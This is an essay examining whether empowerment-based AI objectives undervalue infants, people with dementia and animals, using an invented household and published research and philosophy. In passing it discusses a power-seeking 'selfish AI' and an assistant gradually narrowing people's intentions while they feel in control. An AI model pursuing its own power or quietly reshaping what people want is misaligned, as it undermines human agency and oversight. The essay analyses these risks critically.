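# Do AI objectives that preserve agency undervalue beings with little agency?

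## What it means for an AI system to preserve agency

An agency-preserving objective is a goal that designers give an AI system so that it protects or expands what other beings can do, whatever those beings want. Agency here means the ability to bring about outcomes by one's own actions. Researchers have proposed such objectives for about a decade, at first for robots that share a space with people and more recently for language-model assistants. These objectives may undervalue infants, people with advanced dementia and many animals, whose own actions reliably bring about few outcomes. They also raise a different worry about people who could do a great deal but choose not to.

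An invented household can include all of these cases. An adult lives with her infant son, a dog, and her mother, who has dementia. A lodger upstairs meditates for most of the day. A single AI assistant runs the doors, heating and kitchen, moves light objects, and calls people when something needs attention. It cannot do everything at once, so it has to favour some members of the household over others. The numbers given for the household below are also invented, and come from applying published formulas to it.

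### Why designers leave wants out of the objective

The natural instruction for such an assistant would be to find out what each person wants and help them get it. In much research on assistance, the assistant watches what someone does, infers the goal that would best explain it, and then works towards that goal.

Inferring people's goals from their actions can easily go wrong. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people make choices that do not serve their goals, do not always know what their goals are, and change their minds. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) add that the inference can fail when the assistant considers too many candidate goals, or when the real goal is missing from its list. They illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. The robot wrongly infers that a person is heading for door B when she wants to reach C,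 so it helps her towards the wrong door. A robot that considered only which places she could reach would open both B and C. It would not open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) cite arguments that human goals change and that an observer cannot determine them. They adopt the strong working hypothesis that an assistant can be both safe and useful without any beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

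Another option is to give the machine rules in ordinary language. Salge and Polani (2017) objected in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that robots could not understand a rule such as "do no harm", and that even people who understand it argue in court over what harm is. Language models have since made it much easier for machines to understand such rules, but people still disagree over what counts as harm.

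Some designers also want to protect human agency. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) warns that an assistant could satisfy every preference it detects and still leave people less able to run their own lives. The paper proposes a penalty on any action that the system expects to reduce human agency, which includes freedom from domination and the capacity to keep seeking out goals, as well as control over outcomes. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a goal-free objective to a coding assistant, which fills in predictable code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

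The case for ignoring what household members want seems strongest for those who can do the least, because the infant and the dog cannot state a goal and the grandmother may state a different one every hour.

### Empowerment, measured in bits

Most of these proposals build on a measure from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's 2005 paper *Empowerment*. They wanted to replace the utility functions that engineers design and adjust by hand for each new system with a quantity that would make sense for a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a person with a bank account. They drew on the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves does better on average. But counting moves is too crude, because two moves can lead to the same result and one move can lead to several. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, handles both problems.

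It starts from uncertainty. If S stands for a situation that could turn out in several ways, each with probability p(s), then the uncertainty about S, its entropy, is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Uncertainty is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, the amount that one yes-or-no question can settle. Eight equally likely outcomes have three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions, each ruling out half of the remaining outcomes, to find the right one. A coin that lands heads three times in four has only 0.81 bits per toss, because an observer who guesses heads will usually be right.

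Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let A be what a being does and S the situation it is in some time later. Then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the situation that remains once the action is known. If the action settles the situation completely, nothing remains and the mutual information equals H(S). If the situation would have turned out the same way whatever the being did, the mutual information is zero.

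This quantity depends on how often the being picks each of its actions. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any mix of actions could produce. Empowerment is the channel capacity from a being's actions to its later situation:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is the mix of actions, A is a sequence of n actions starting now, and S is the situation n steps later. In the original definition, S is what the being can sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Du and colleagues want to measure someone else's empowerment from outside, so they use the state of the world instead. If the grandmother switches on a lamp in another room and never notices, that counts as control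 only under Du and colleagues' definition.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work on the measure, shows that if each action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the being can reach. If the adult in the kitchen can bring about eight different situations in the next few minutes, her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. She would need sixteen situations to gain one more bit, whereas someone with a single possible future would gain one bit from a second. Extra actions increase empowerment only if they lead to new situations. A walker on a grid who can step in four directions or stand still has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but on open ground they end on only 61 different squares, so the walker's empowerment is 5.9 bits.

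Empowerment falls steeply when actions are unreliable. Suppose the grandmother has a panel with two buttons, one for the radio and one for the lamp, but the contacts are so worn that 25% of presses operate the wrong device. The lecture notes *Channel Capacity* (Roweis, 2006) derive the capacity of such a channel as 1 − H₂(f), where f is the chance of error and H₂(f) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. With f at 0.25, the capacity is 1 − 0.81, or about 0.19 bits. A panel that ignored her and picked at random would be right half the time, so hers is midway between chance and full control, yet it scores less than a fifth of what a working panel would.

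The measure is less sensitive to confusion. Suppose an electrician repairs the panel but the grandmother has forgotten which button does what. Her score rises to a full bit because her presses now determine the outcome, even if it isn't the one she wanted. Heitzig and Potham therefore criticise the measure for ignoring goals and bounded rationality, the fact that people do not always choose the action that best serves their goal. It also has no rule for combining the scores of several people. Their own power metric is meant to fix these problems, and reflects how many possible goals a person would attain and how reliably.

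Some recent assistants use a variant called effective empowerment, which is the information a being's actions carry about its later situation, given how it actually behaves. This variant drops the search for the mix of actions that would maximize this information, so options the being never uses add nothing.

Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ greatly. The lodger could reach the same eight situations as the adult, so his empowerment is also 3 bits. But if he sits on his cushion every afternoon without fail, his effective empowerment over those hours is zero, because an action that was certain in advance carries no information. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses effective empowerment partly because the system only has samples of how people actually behave, not of other ways they could behave.

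The names are easy to confuse. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses "empowerment" to mean the effective kind. It gives the example of two people in locked rooms, and says that the one with a key has more empowerment even if they never choose to leave. This seems wrong by the paper's own formula. An unused key increases what its owner could do but does not change their behaviour, so the example fits empowerment in the 2005 sense.

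### What "undervalue" can mean

A score in bits measures agency, which can vary independently of autonomy, welfare and moral status. Philosophers often reserve the word "agency" for intentional action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also describes broader senses. In the broad sense that matters for these objectives, an infant and a dog both have some agency. Autonomy is more demanding. It is the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, according to the encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Welfare, as the entry *Well-Being* uses the term, is what is ultimately good for someone. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, according to *The Grounds of Moral Status*, and a being whose interests count in that way is a moral patient.

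The grandmother has lost some agency and probably more autonomy. Her welfare may be high or low on a given day. Her moral status has not changed according to what the encyclopedia calls the commonsense view, which grants full status to infants and to people with severe cognitive impairments. That view gives most animals a lower status, and philosophers have found the difference very difficult to justify.

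The complaint that an objective undervalues a being can mean that the being scores low, that the assistant gains little by helping it, or that the objective doesn't count it at all.

An infant in a cot can lie quiet, and nobody comes, or cry, and somebody comes one time in five. Roweis works out the capacity of this kind of asymmetric channel, and his figures give the infant a score of 0.11 bits, compared with 3 for the mother. As a measurement, the score is no more objectionable than a record of the infant's weight, but it would be objectionable to read it as a measure of how much the infant matters.

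However, an assistant that maximises empowerment responds to changes in the score, and a person with a low score can have more to gain. Du and colleagues multiply the person's estimated empowerment by a coefficient and add the result to the assistant's other rewards. Suppose the household's assistant is rewarded in a similar way for the sum of everyone's empowerment. If it passes on the infant's cries so that somebody comes four times in five, his score rises by half a bit, to 0.62 bits. If it spends the same effort on opening a ninth possibility to his mother, her score rises by log₂ 9 − log₂ 8, or 0.17 bits. The assistant therefore helps the infant, even though his score is much lower. But if the grandmother's illness advances until nothing the assistant does can give her actions any more effect, it gets no reward for helping her, even by bringing a warm blanket, unless some other part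 of the objective provides for it.

Even a gain of zero does not show that a being has lower moral status. The encyclopedia's entry on moral status warns against inferring a being's status from the strength of the reasons to help it, because two beings of equal status may benefit very differently from the same aid. An AI with such an objective could therefore give the grandmother less help without implying that she matters less. Whether it gives her the right amount depends on whether control is the benefit she needs.

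Exclusion works differently because it makes the size of a being's score or gain irrelevant. In the setting Yang and colleagues study, the assistant maximises one user's empowerment. The objective leaves out bystanders, whom the assistant affects but does not serve, and the researchers measure their losses separately, as a side effect. If the manufacturer of the household's assistant registers only the adult as its user, the infant's half a bit does not count. Heitzig and Potham add up power across a whole population, but only of humans. Their sum would leave out the dog, even though it can cross the garden, fetch a toy and wake the house, and may well have more agency than the infant.

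## The case for assistants that protect what people can do

The core of the case for agency-preserving objectives is that people want different things, but most of what they want depends on the same few abilities. The adult in the household may want to cook, go for a walk or call her sister, and all of these require her to move about, open doors and use her hands. Even if an assistant can't tell which she wants, or she changes her mind, it can be fairly confident that she is better off with all three activities open to her.

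The reasoning draws on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as surviving and gathering resources, because these help with almost anything. Researchers usually cite it as a warning about what a powerful AI might do at people's expense. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) applies it to helping others. If nearly everyone benefits from the same intermediate goals, a helper can support those without knowing the final one.

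Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that being able to reach many future states is among the most general of these goals, citing a theorem by Turner and colleagues. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first plus other futures. A goal drawn at random is then more likely to favour the second action. The theorem applies to agents that choose optimally, and Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing about any particular goal.

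### Asimov's laws as measures of control

Salge and Polani applied this kind of thinking to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's robots must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani wanted robots to have roughly these properties without needing to understand the words, so they matched each law with a channel capacity. Human empowerment, measured from the person's actions to what she later senses, stands in for the law against harm. Transfer empowerment, from the person's actions to what the robot later senses, stands in for obedience. Robot empowerment, from the robot's actions to what it later senses, stands in for self-preservation.

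In one simulation, a laser beam stops a person but does not affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so that she can get past. The robot prefers this position only when she is close enough to the beam for it to restrict her. Positions right beside her score badly because the robot would be in her way. These preferences arise without any rule about lasers or personal space. The robot also doesn't need a separate rule against killing, because a dead person's actions affect nothing and her empowerment is zero.

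Transfer empowerment rewards a robot for responding reliably to a person. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see her, so she can control where it goes. Salge and Polani expect that people could learn to direct such a robot by gesture.

Ranking the three measures strictly would not work, because the robot could nearly always find some tiny gain in human empowerment and would never get to the other two. A weighted sum avoids this problem but can violate the order of Asimov's laws. In a dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion with a combined objective first saved itself, while the player took minor damage, and then shot the enemies. Salge and Polani think this may have been in the player's interest, because a dead companion could not have helped later. They conjecture that human empowerment alone, measured over a long enough period, would produce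 all three kinds of behaviour.

Measuring what people can do over only a short period can mislead a robot. An environmental law restricts people now and benefits them decades later, so a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would count the restriction but not the benefit. The robot also has to recognise who counts as a person and know what that person can do and perceive. Salge and Polani offered their simulations as proofs of principle, and did not present the three measures as a complete ethics for robots.

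### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested whether empowerment could work as well as guessing what someone wants. They placed a simulated person on a grid, surrounded on all four sides by blocks too heavy for her to move. An assistant could move the blocks but could not see her goal.

An assistant that inferred the person's goal from her steps succeeded in all 100 trials when it considered only two possible goals and one of them was right. She needed 2.6 steps on average. The assistant succeeded in only half the trials when it treated every square as a possible goal, and in 55% when the real goal was missing from its short list. In the failed trials, it put a block on top of the goal, so she could not reach it and stopped beside it. Because she no longer moved, the assistant learned nothing that could correct its mistake. The assistant that maximised her empowerment succeeded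 every time, though she needed 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the possible goals are few and known.

Their second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's commands but could not see the flags. Twenty people aged 21 to 49 played 50 rounds with a copilot trained to value empowerment and 50 with one that was not. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. They also said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. Their ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly between the two copilots once the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

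The real measure takes too long to compute during a game, so Du and colleagues estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each moment and measuring how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied. This estimate rewards a steady, manoeuvrable craft, whoever is steering it. The result is therefore good evidence that stability helps, but weaker evidence that the copilot increased the player's own influence. Weighting the bonus too heavily made the copilot hover and prevented any landing.

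Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator to try out other people's actions. They call the agent that needs help the leader, and they measure its choice in three ways:

Discrete choice = the number of states the leader may be in after n steps

Entropic choice = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ)

Immediate choice = H(π(a | sₜ))

Here sₜ is the present state, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state n steps later, and π gives the probability of each action the leader might take next. Entropic choice is the uncertainty about which state the leader will reach. It equals effective empowerment if every action has a single result. Immediate choice covers only the next step and assumes that different actions lead to different states. It takes little compute, but a leader with one obviously best move scores low even if its position is good.

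In a small maze, the helper learned to hold a door open by standing on a switch, so that the leader could reach an apple. It did so only when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another maze, the apple lay in a dead end. A far-sighted helper kept out of the way, but a short-sighted one blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few next moves. A helper using Du and colleagues' method also blocked it at two of the three planning horizons that Franzmeyer and colleagues tried.

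In harder tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded helpers only for the leader's immediate choice. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, such a helper did about as well as one rewarded for collecting apples. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers and did better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers think this is because the leader's reward changed only when a pursuer caught it, whereas its immediate choice gave the helpers something to learn from at every moment.

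*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* took up the problem of scale. Its objective adds up effective empowerment over time:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Aₜ is the person's action at time t, S⁺ is a state at some randomly chosen later time, and γ is a number below 1 that makes the distant future count for less. To estimate this without a model of the world, the researchers used contrastive learning, which here trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs of a moment and a later state from mismatched ones. One part of the network sees the person's action and another does not. If knowing the action makes it much easier to pick out the later state that really occurred, the action had a large influence, and the assistant receives a large reward.

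The researchers tested the method on Du and colleagues' grid with up to ten blocks and on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random on the more crowded grids, and the new method did much better than both. In the most cramped Overcooked kitchen, teams with the new assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward and 5 for Du and colleagues' method.

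The paper also proves a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. For sufficiently long horizons,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where J is the reward the person obtains, averaged over many possible goals and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, β is how reliably her choices follow her goal, and e is about 2.72. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state can eventually be reached, so it promises little to someone with one particular goal.

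The same inequality limits effective empowerment for people whose choices follow their goals poorly. Because J cannot exceed 1, E cannot exceed (β/e)². If the grandmother's choices follow her goals a tenth as reliably as her daughter's, the ceiling on her effective empowerment is a hundredth of her daughter's, whatever the assistant does.

### Writing the predictable code

By 2025, researchers had applied the idea to language models. Coding assistants often frustrate programmers by suggesting a long block of code that begins well but then makes a wrong assumption. Programmers who accept the code have to repair it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* proposes training the assistant to stop when it reaches a real decision.

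The method follows from a simple inequality. The information that the programmer's next piece of text carries about the finished program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that piece of text, so predictable typing, like the lodger's sitting, adds almost nothing to her effective empowerment. The researchers therefore took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how likely the following text was. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold:

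longest continuation such that −log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η

A small η makes the assistant stop early. In the household, an assistant following the same principle would switch on the kettle that the adult always switches on at seven, but leave dinner to her.

In the simulated tests, a second language model played the programmer and attempted 554 competition problems. One simulated programmer solved 28% of them with the strongest version of the assistant, which was built on a small Llama model. It solved 17% with the same model without the training, and about 10% with versions trained on continuations of fixed or random length. A different simulated programmer solved 18% with the trained assistant and 7% with the best alternative.

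Eighteen people then tried the empowerment assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions on one of two Python problems, without knowing which they were using. Fourteen preferred the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. They did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant.

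Programmers in the study liked an assistant that interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were about half as long. This fits the theory, but people might prefer brief suggestions for reasons unrelated to control. The likelihood threshold for suggesting a continuation was also looser, at 6% for the human programmers compared with about 80% in the simulations.

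### Keeping options open for the AI

Research on side effects offers another way to protect options. Its aim is to stop an AI system from causing needless damage while it does some other job, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compare the present state with a baseline, the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing. The penalty is

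(1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all N possible states s, and R(x; s) measures how easily the system can get from x to s. R is 1 if the system is already there, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if s is out of reach. Suppose the household has eight possible states, four with the grandmother's cup whole and four with it broken. If the assistant breaks the cup, it can never get back to the first four. Ignoring the cost of extra steps, the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5.

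Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), replaces states with goals. Designers give the system a collection of auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalise each action a by

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the system could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking the action. The system subtracts a scaled version of this penalty from the reward for its main job. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses.

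Both formulas track what the AI can still bring about, and neither has a term for any person or animal. If the assistant locks the grandmother in her bedroom, she cannot leave, but the assistant can unlock the door in one step, so every state with the door open is at most one step further away for the assistant. If each step reduces R by 1%, the relative reachability penalty is at most 0.01, a fiftieth of the penalty for the cup. Attainable utility preservation has the same gap, because locking a door that the assistant can open at will hardly changes what the assistant could achieve.

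This indifference has one advantage for beings with little agency. If the assistant's description of the world includes the dog, killing the dog makes every state with a living dog unreachable, and relative reachability penalises the assistant for that. The dog doesn't need agency to be protected, but it is protected for the same reason as the cup.

### Changing goals and long horizons

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* warns that an assistant could satisfy people and still leave them with less agency. Many definitions of safe AI treat human intentions as a fixed standard, but the paper argues that people form intentions in response to their surroundings, and that a powerful AI would be a large part of those surroundings. A system rewarded for satisfying people's intentions can earn more by serving those intentions better or by making them easier to satisfy. People might keep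 feeling in control while the system narrowed what they wanted. The paper therefore calls for AI systems to calculate a penalty for lost agency separately from reward, if necessary for every individual an action affects.

The online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* illustrates the argument with a simulation. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, though their values drift at random. An AI recommends the action that currently looks best and raises its value with a push 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person comes to choose only one of the four. This happens even if the AI keeps a fixed record of the person's original values.

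The person's total reward goes up, so the simulation shows a loss of variety rather than welfare. The simulation also assumes that a recommendation makes an action more valuable, which is much of what the argument has to establish for real people. It does show that a very weak influence can add up if it always pushes the same way. One reader objected that people value having good options, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve them. Catalin Mitelut, who wrote the summary, replied that agency needs priority over other values, probably outside the ordinary optimisation, because human values are flexible and biology sets no hard limit on how far they can be depleted.

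Jacob Cannell goes further in the 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that a safe AI only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of human values. The further ahead one plans, the more similar the best plans for different goals become, because nearly all of them begin with gaining knowledge, health, wealth and influence. An AI that pursued these on someone's behalf would be doing what that person would want under almost any long-term values. Cannell adds that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so an AI that made today's version of them permanent could do lasting damage.

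The essay also makes an engineering argument. A selfish AI would predict possible futures, estimate its own power in each, and steer towards the one where it has the most. An altruistic AI would do the same with someone else's power. Since the two would share almost all their machinery, Cannell expects most technical objections to the altruistic AI to apply equally to the selfish one. For example, if empowerment is too hard to estimate, the dangerous, selfish AI won't work either.

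This is a better answer to doubts about whether such an AI could be built than to doubts about whether it would be good for people. Cannell accepts that it would sacrifice some short-term benefit for long-term power, and suggests using learned human values to cover the short term. The adult, with decades ahead of her, may gain a great deal from that trade. Her mother has less time to use any power she gains, and depends more on the short-term benefits that empowerment does not supply.

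### Who took part in the tests

Most of the people in these experiments were simulated. Salge and Polani used simulated figures in rooms and a game. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested only software agents. The Overcooked cook in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* was a program trained to imitate human players. The paper compares a good assistant to a parent who empowers a child, but none of its tests involved a child. The human participants were Du and colleagues' 20 players and the 18 programmers. Du and colleagues mention care for the elderly as a possible use, but their oldest player was 49. No experiment included an infant, a person with dementia or an animal.

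The closest any of them came was in Du and colleagues' preliminary tests of Lunar Lander, where one simulated pilot never touched the controls. It never landed successfully alone, but landed 5.9% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 9.7% with the empowerment copilot. The pilot benefited because the empowerment copilot's bonus depended on how the spacecraft could move, not on anything the pilot did. If the bonus had measured the influence of the pilot's own behaviour, there would have been none to increase.

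## The objection that control is the wrong thing to measure for dependants

Critics of agency-preserving objectives argue that a measure of control leaves out most of what matters to people who depend on others. The simulated pilot who never touched the controls needed only a safe landing, but an infant or a dying woman needs food, warmth, company and relief from pain, whether or not these let them do more. Some critics would have an assistant measure welfare, and others would have it learn from what good carers do.

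### A room for the adult or relief for the infant

Suppose again that the household's assistant earns a reward equal to the sum of everyone's empowerment. The adult can bring about eight outcomes, and a locked room in the house would let her bring about sixteen. The infant has an earache. The assistant has time either to unlock the room or to call somebody who will give him a painkiller. With or without the pain, he can lie quiet or cry, and one cry in five brings somebody. The gains are therefore

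Unlocking the room: log₂ 16 − log₂ 8 = 1 bit

Relieving the pain: 0.11 − 0.11 = 0 bits

The assistant unlocks the room, even if the adult has no plans to go in.

The assistant did help the infant when passing on his cries gained more than giving his mother a ninth possibility, so his low score does not cause this result. A small gain is a separate problem. The assistant would choose unlocking the room, for a whole bit, over passing on his cries, for half a bit. Designers could reverse that choice by counting each of the infant's bits three times.

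No such weighting would get him the painkiller, because the earache has not taken away any of his choices, and any multiple of zero is zero. This includes the extra protection Heitzig and Potham give to a person's last bit of choice. The severity of the pain makes no difference either. If the adult already had a thousand possible outcomes, one more would be worth about 0.001 bits, and the assistant would still choose to add it over relieving the infant's pain.

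Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, write that any overall justification for harming a being with moral status must take the harm into account. A similar requirement seems reasonable for leaving a being in pain. An assistant could have a good reason to make the infant wait, for example if his mother were trapped in a burning room. But an assistant that maximized summed empowerment would make that decision without counting the infant's pain.

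Effective empowerment can give an even worse answer. Suppose the infant in pain cries about half the time, in bursts that nobody can predict. Somebody then comes on one occasion in ten, and his effective empowerment is

H₂(0.1) − ½ × H₂(0.2) = 0.47 − 0.36 = 0.11 bits

After the painkiller, he sleeps without crying, so his effective empowerment is zero during those hours. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would count his relief as a small loss.

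### When control will not return

Defenders can reply that the earache is an unusual case, because pain and illness usually reduce control. If a migraine leaves the adult able only to lie in a dark room, curing it restores her eight outcomes and earns the assistant three bits. The infant has decades of control ahead of him, so an assistant that plans far enough into the future would treat any infection that could deafen or kill him.

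This reply covers a large part of medicine, but it counts relief only as a means to control, so it fails when relief leaves control unchanged or reduces it. Both happen in palliative care, which aims at comfort when a cure is no longer possible. Suppose the grandmother is dying and in pain. While she is awake, the repaired panel with its two buttons gives her one bit. A strong painkiller would make her too drowsy to press either button, so the formula scores the drug at minus one bit. Looking further ahead doesn't change this, because she will not recover. Once she is too weak to press the buttons even without the drug, the formula gives the same score whether she is comfortable or in agony.

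Cannell would use learned human values to cover the short term. But a woman with a few days to live has only a short term, so her care would depend entirely on those values. The empowerment part of the objective would add nothing or would count against the drug.

### Fun and freedom from pain as ends

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection in the discussion of Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Cannell had written that the drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity and even fun can all be derived from empowerment. Byrnes thought this could mean either that people seek fun because they expect it to make them more powerful, or that evolution gave people a taste for fun because that taste tended to make their ancestors more powerful and so helped them leave more descendants.

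Byrnes accepted the second reading and rejected the first. People and animals start doing things for fun long before they have any reason to think it will increase their power. They want to have fun, and not to suffer, as ends in themselves. An AI that aimed only to empower people would therefore pursue something different from what they want for themselves.

Cannell replied that the second reading was mostly the intended one, which concedes a good deal. If a liking for play evolved because it led to power, that explains why the infant enjoys his rattle, but he enjoys it no less if it never leads to power. Pain may likewise have evolved to protect the body, but people still suffer from it when it can no longer do so. Cannell also maintained that nearly all the values that depart from empowerment concern sex, but the dying woman's wish for relief is an obvious exception.

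Byrnes also doubted that such an AI would want people to spend what they had saved. Cannell agreed that long-term planning favours saving, and suggested making the AI discount the future about as steeply as people do. An AI that used an average person's discount rate would still hold back too much of the grandmother's savings.

Another reader asked how the AI would respond to someone who chose to die after a very long and full life. Cannell expected an AI that served only that person's empowerment to oppose the choice, and thought this was right. Cannell argued that people who want to die are suffering, and that nearly all of them would prefer to end the suffering and live. But this answer relies on suffering being bad, which empowerment does not measure. The grandmother also does not have the option of ending her suffering and living on.

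The argument for counting suffering directly goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and its best-known modern defender is Peter Singer. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. If two beings suffer equally, it is arbitrary to count one's pain for less because of its sex, race or species. Sentience, the capacity for suffering and enjoyment, is therefore enough for a being to count morally. As Peter Carruthers points out in *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, Singer does not derive this conclusion from utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much welfare as possible. The argument is meant to persuade people whatever their moral theory, so a designer could accept it without wanting an assistant to maximise happiness.

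In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Bonnie Steinbock replied to Singer that people do not treat animals differently merely because they have fur or feathers. Sexists are wrong to say that women cannot benefit from education, she argued, but cows and dogs really cannot. She added that intelligence also seems relevant because of its connection with moral responsibility. These differences explain why nobody should send a dog to school or blame it for a theft, but not why an assistant should ignore its broken leg.

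Sentience would bring the infant, the grandmother and the dog within the assistant's concern, but it does not guarantee them equal treatment in every respect. In *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009), Singer argues for replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers humans and animals. Equal concern for pain is therefore compatible with unequal protection against death, and many people who care for disabled relatives object strongly to that unequal protection.

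### Does moral status depend on reason?

A designer might instead defend the formula by saying that agency is what makes beings matter in the first place. Some philosophers make a similar claim about a richer kind of agency than control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes accounts that base full moral status, the status of an ordinary adult, on self-consciousness or practical rationality. Practical rationality is the capacity to govern one's actions by reasoning about them. Followers of Kant hold that a being with this capacity deserves respect, so nobody may use it merely as a means. Contractualists think of morality as a relationship between beings who can justify their actions to one another, and they give full status to those who can take part.

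People with the most severe cognitive disabilities may never have these capacities. Jeff McMahan has written about this problem since the 1990s. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, he describes asking students why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel. They always mention mental capacities such as self-consciousness and planning, and he thinks they are right. He then considers conscious human beings whose inborn capacities and potential are no higher than a chimpanzee's. If higher status comes from higher capacities, these people seem to lack that status. This group excludes the infant, who will develop such capacities, and the grandmother, who once had them.

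McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, presents this as a problem of consistency. Most people would let surgeons kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody proposes killing a human being with similar or lower capacities, even to save several others. McMahan argues that no one has reconciled these beliefs. He thinks that only persons, meaning beings with capacities such as self-consciousness, caring or acting on reasons, have the stronger protection against being sacrificed. He would close most of the gap between how we treat animals and how we treat humans with similar capacities by treating animals better, but he admits that raising the question could lead to worse treatment of disabled people.

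Participants at a 2008 conference on cognitive disability pressed Singer on this, and one asked whether such work could achieve anything beyond an "ethics of exclusion". In *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), the literary scholar Michael Bérubé, who spoke there, gave Singer credit for staying through two days of sessions in a largely hostile environment.

Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects to McMahan's position on the grounds that any line between persons and other beings is arbitrary, since a tiny difference in mental capacity would produce an enormous difference in status. McMahan has proposed an intermediate status to make the difference less abrupt, but Ebert thinks this does not solve the problem. A related difficulty is that if status rises with capacity, beings with minds far above ours might deserve more protection than we do. McMahan finds this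 plausible if they had capacities of a new kind. Allen Buchanan answers that increasing the capacities that make someone a person would only produce an enhanced person with the same status.

Others give all human beings full status because of their relation to other humans. According to the encyclopedia's entry, Thomas Scanlon holds that if a being is born to humans, other humans have a strong reason to accept that they must justify their actions to it, if necessary through a trustee who objects on its behalf. McMahan points out that intelligent Martians would not have this reason. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, he also rejects the argument that all humans share a rational nature even if some of them cannot reason. Some philosophers reply that this misunderstands the word "human". In their view, people learn what a human being is partly by learning how to treat one, so nobody first identifies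 a human by biology and then looks for a reason to respect them.

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, doubts that anyone can say for certain that a particular human being has an animal's cognitive capacities. McMahan answers that every human brain passes through such a stage before birth, and that development could stop there. But he acknowledges Kittay's observation that some people with severe disabilities clearly appreciate music. If no animal can do so, he says, those people may not belong in his category.

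Such uncertainty matters for an assistant that estimates agency from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a strong presumption that every human being has full moral status, because observers tend to underestimate people with cognitive disabilities and these mistakes can do terrible harm. The presumption can also become self-fulfilling, because people develop further when others treat them as able to respond. Family members and professionals report noticing more wishes and moods the longer they spend with someone who at first seemed unresponsive. An assistant that recorded no agency in such a person and stopped interacting with her might never find out that it was wrong.

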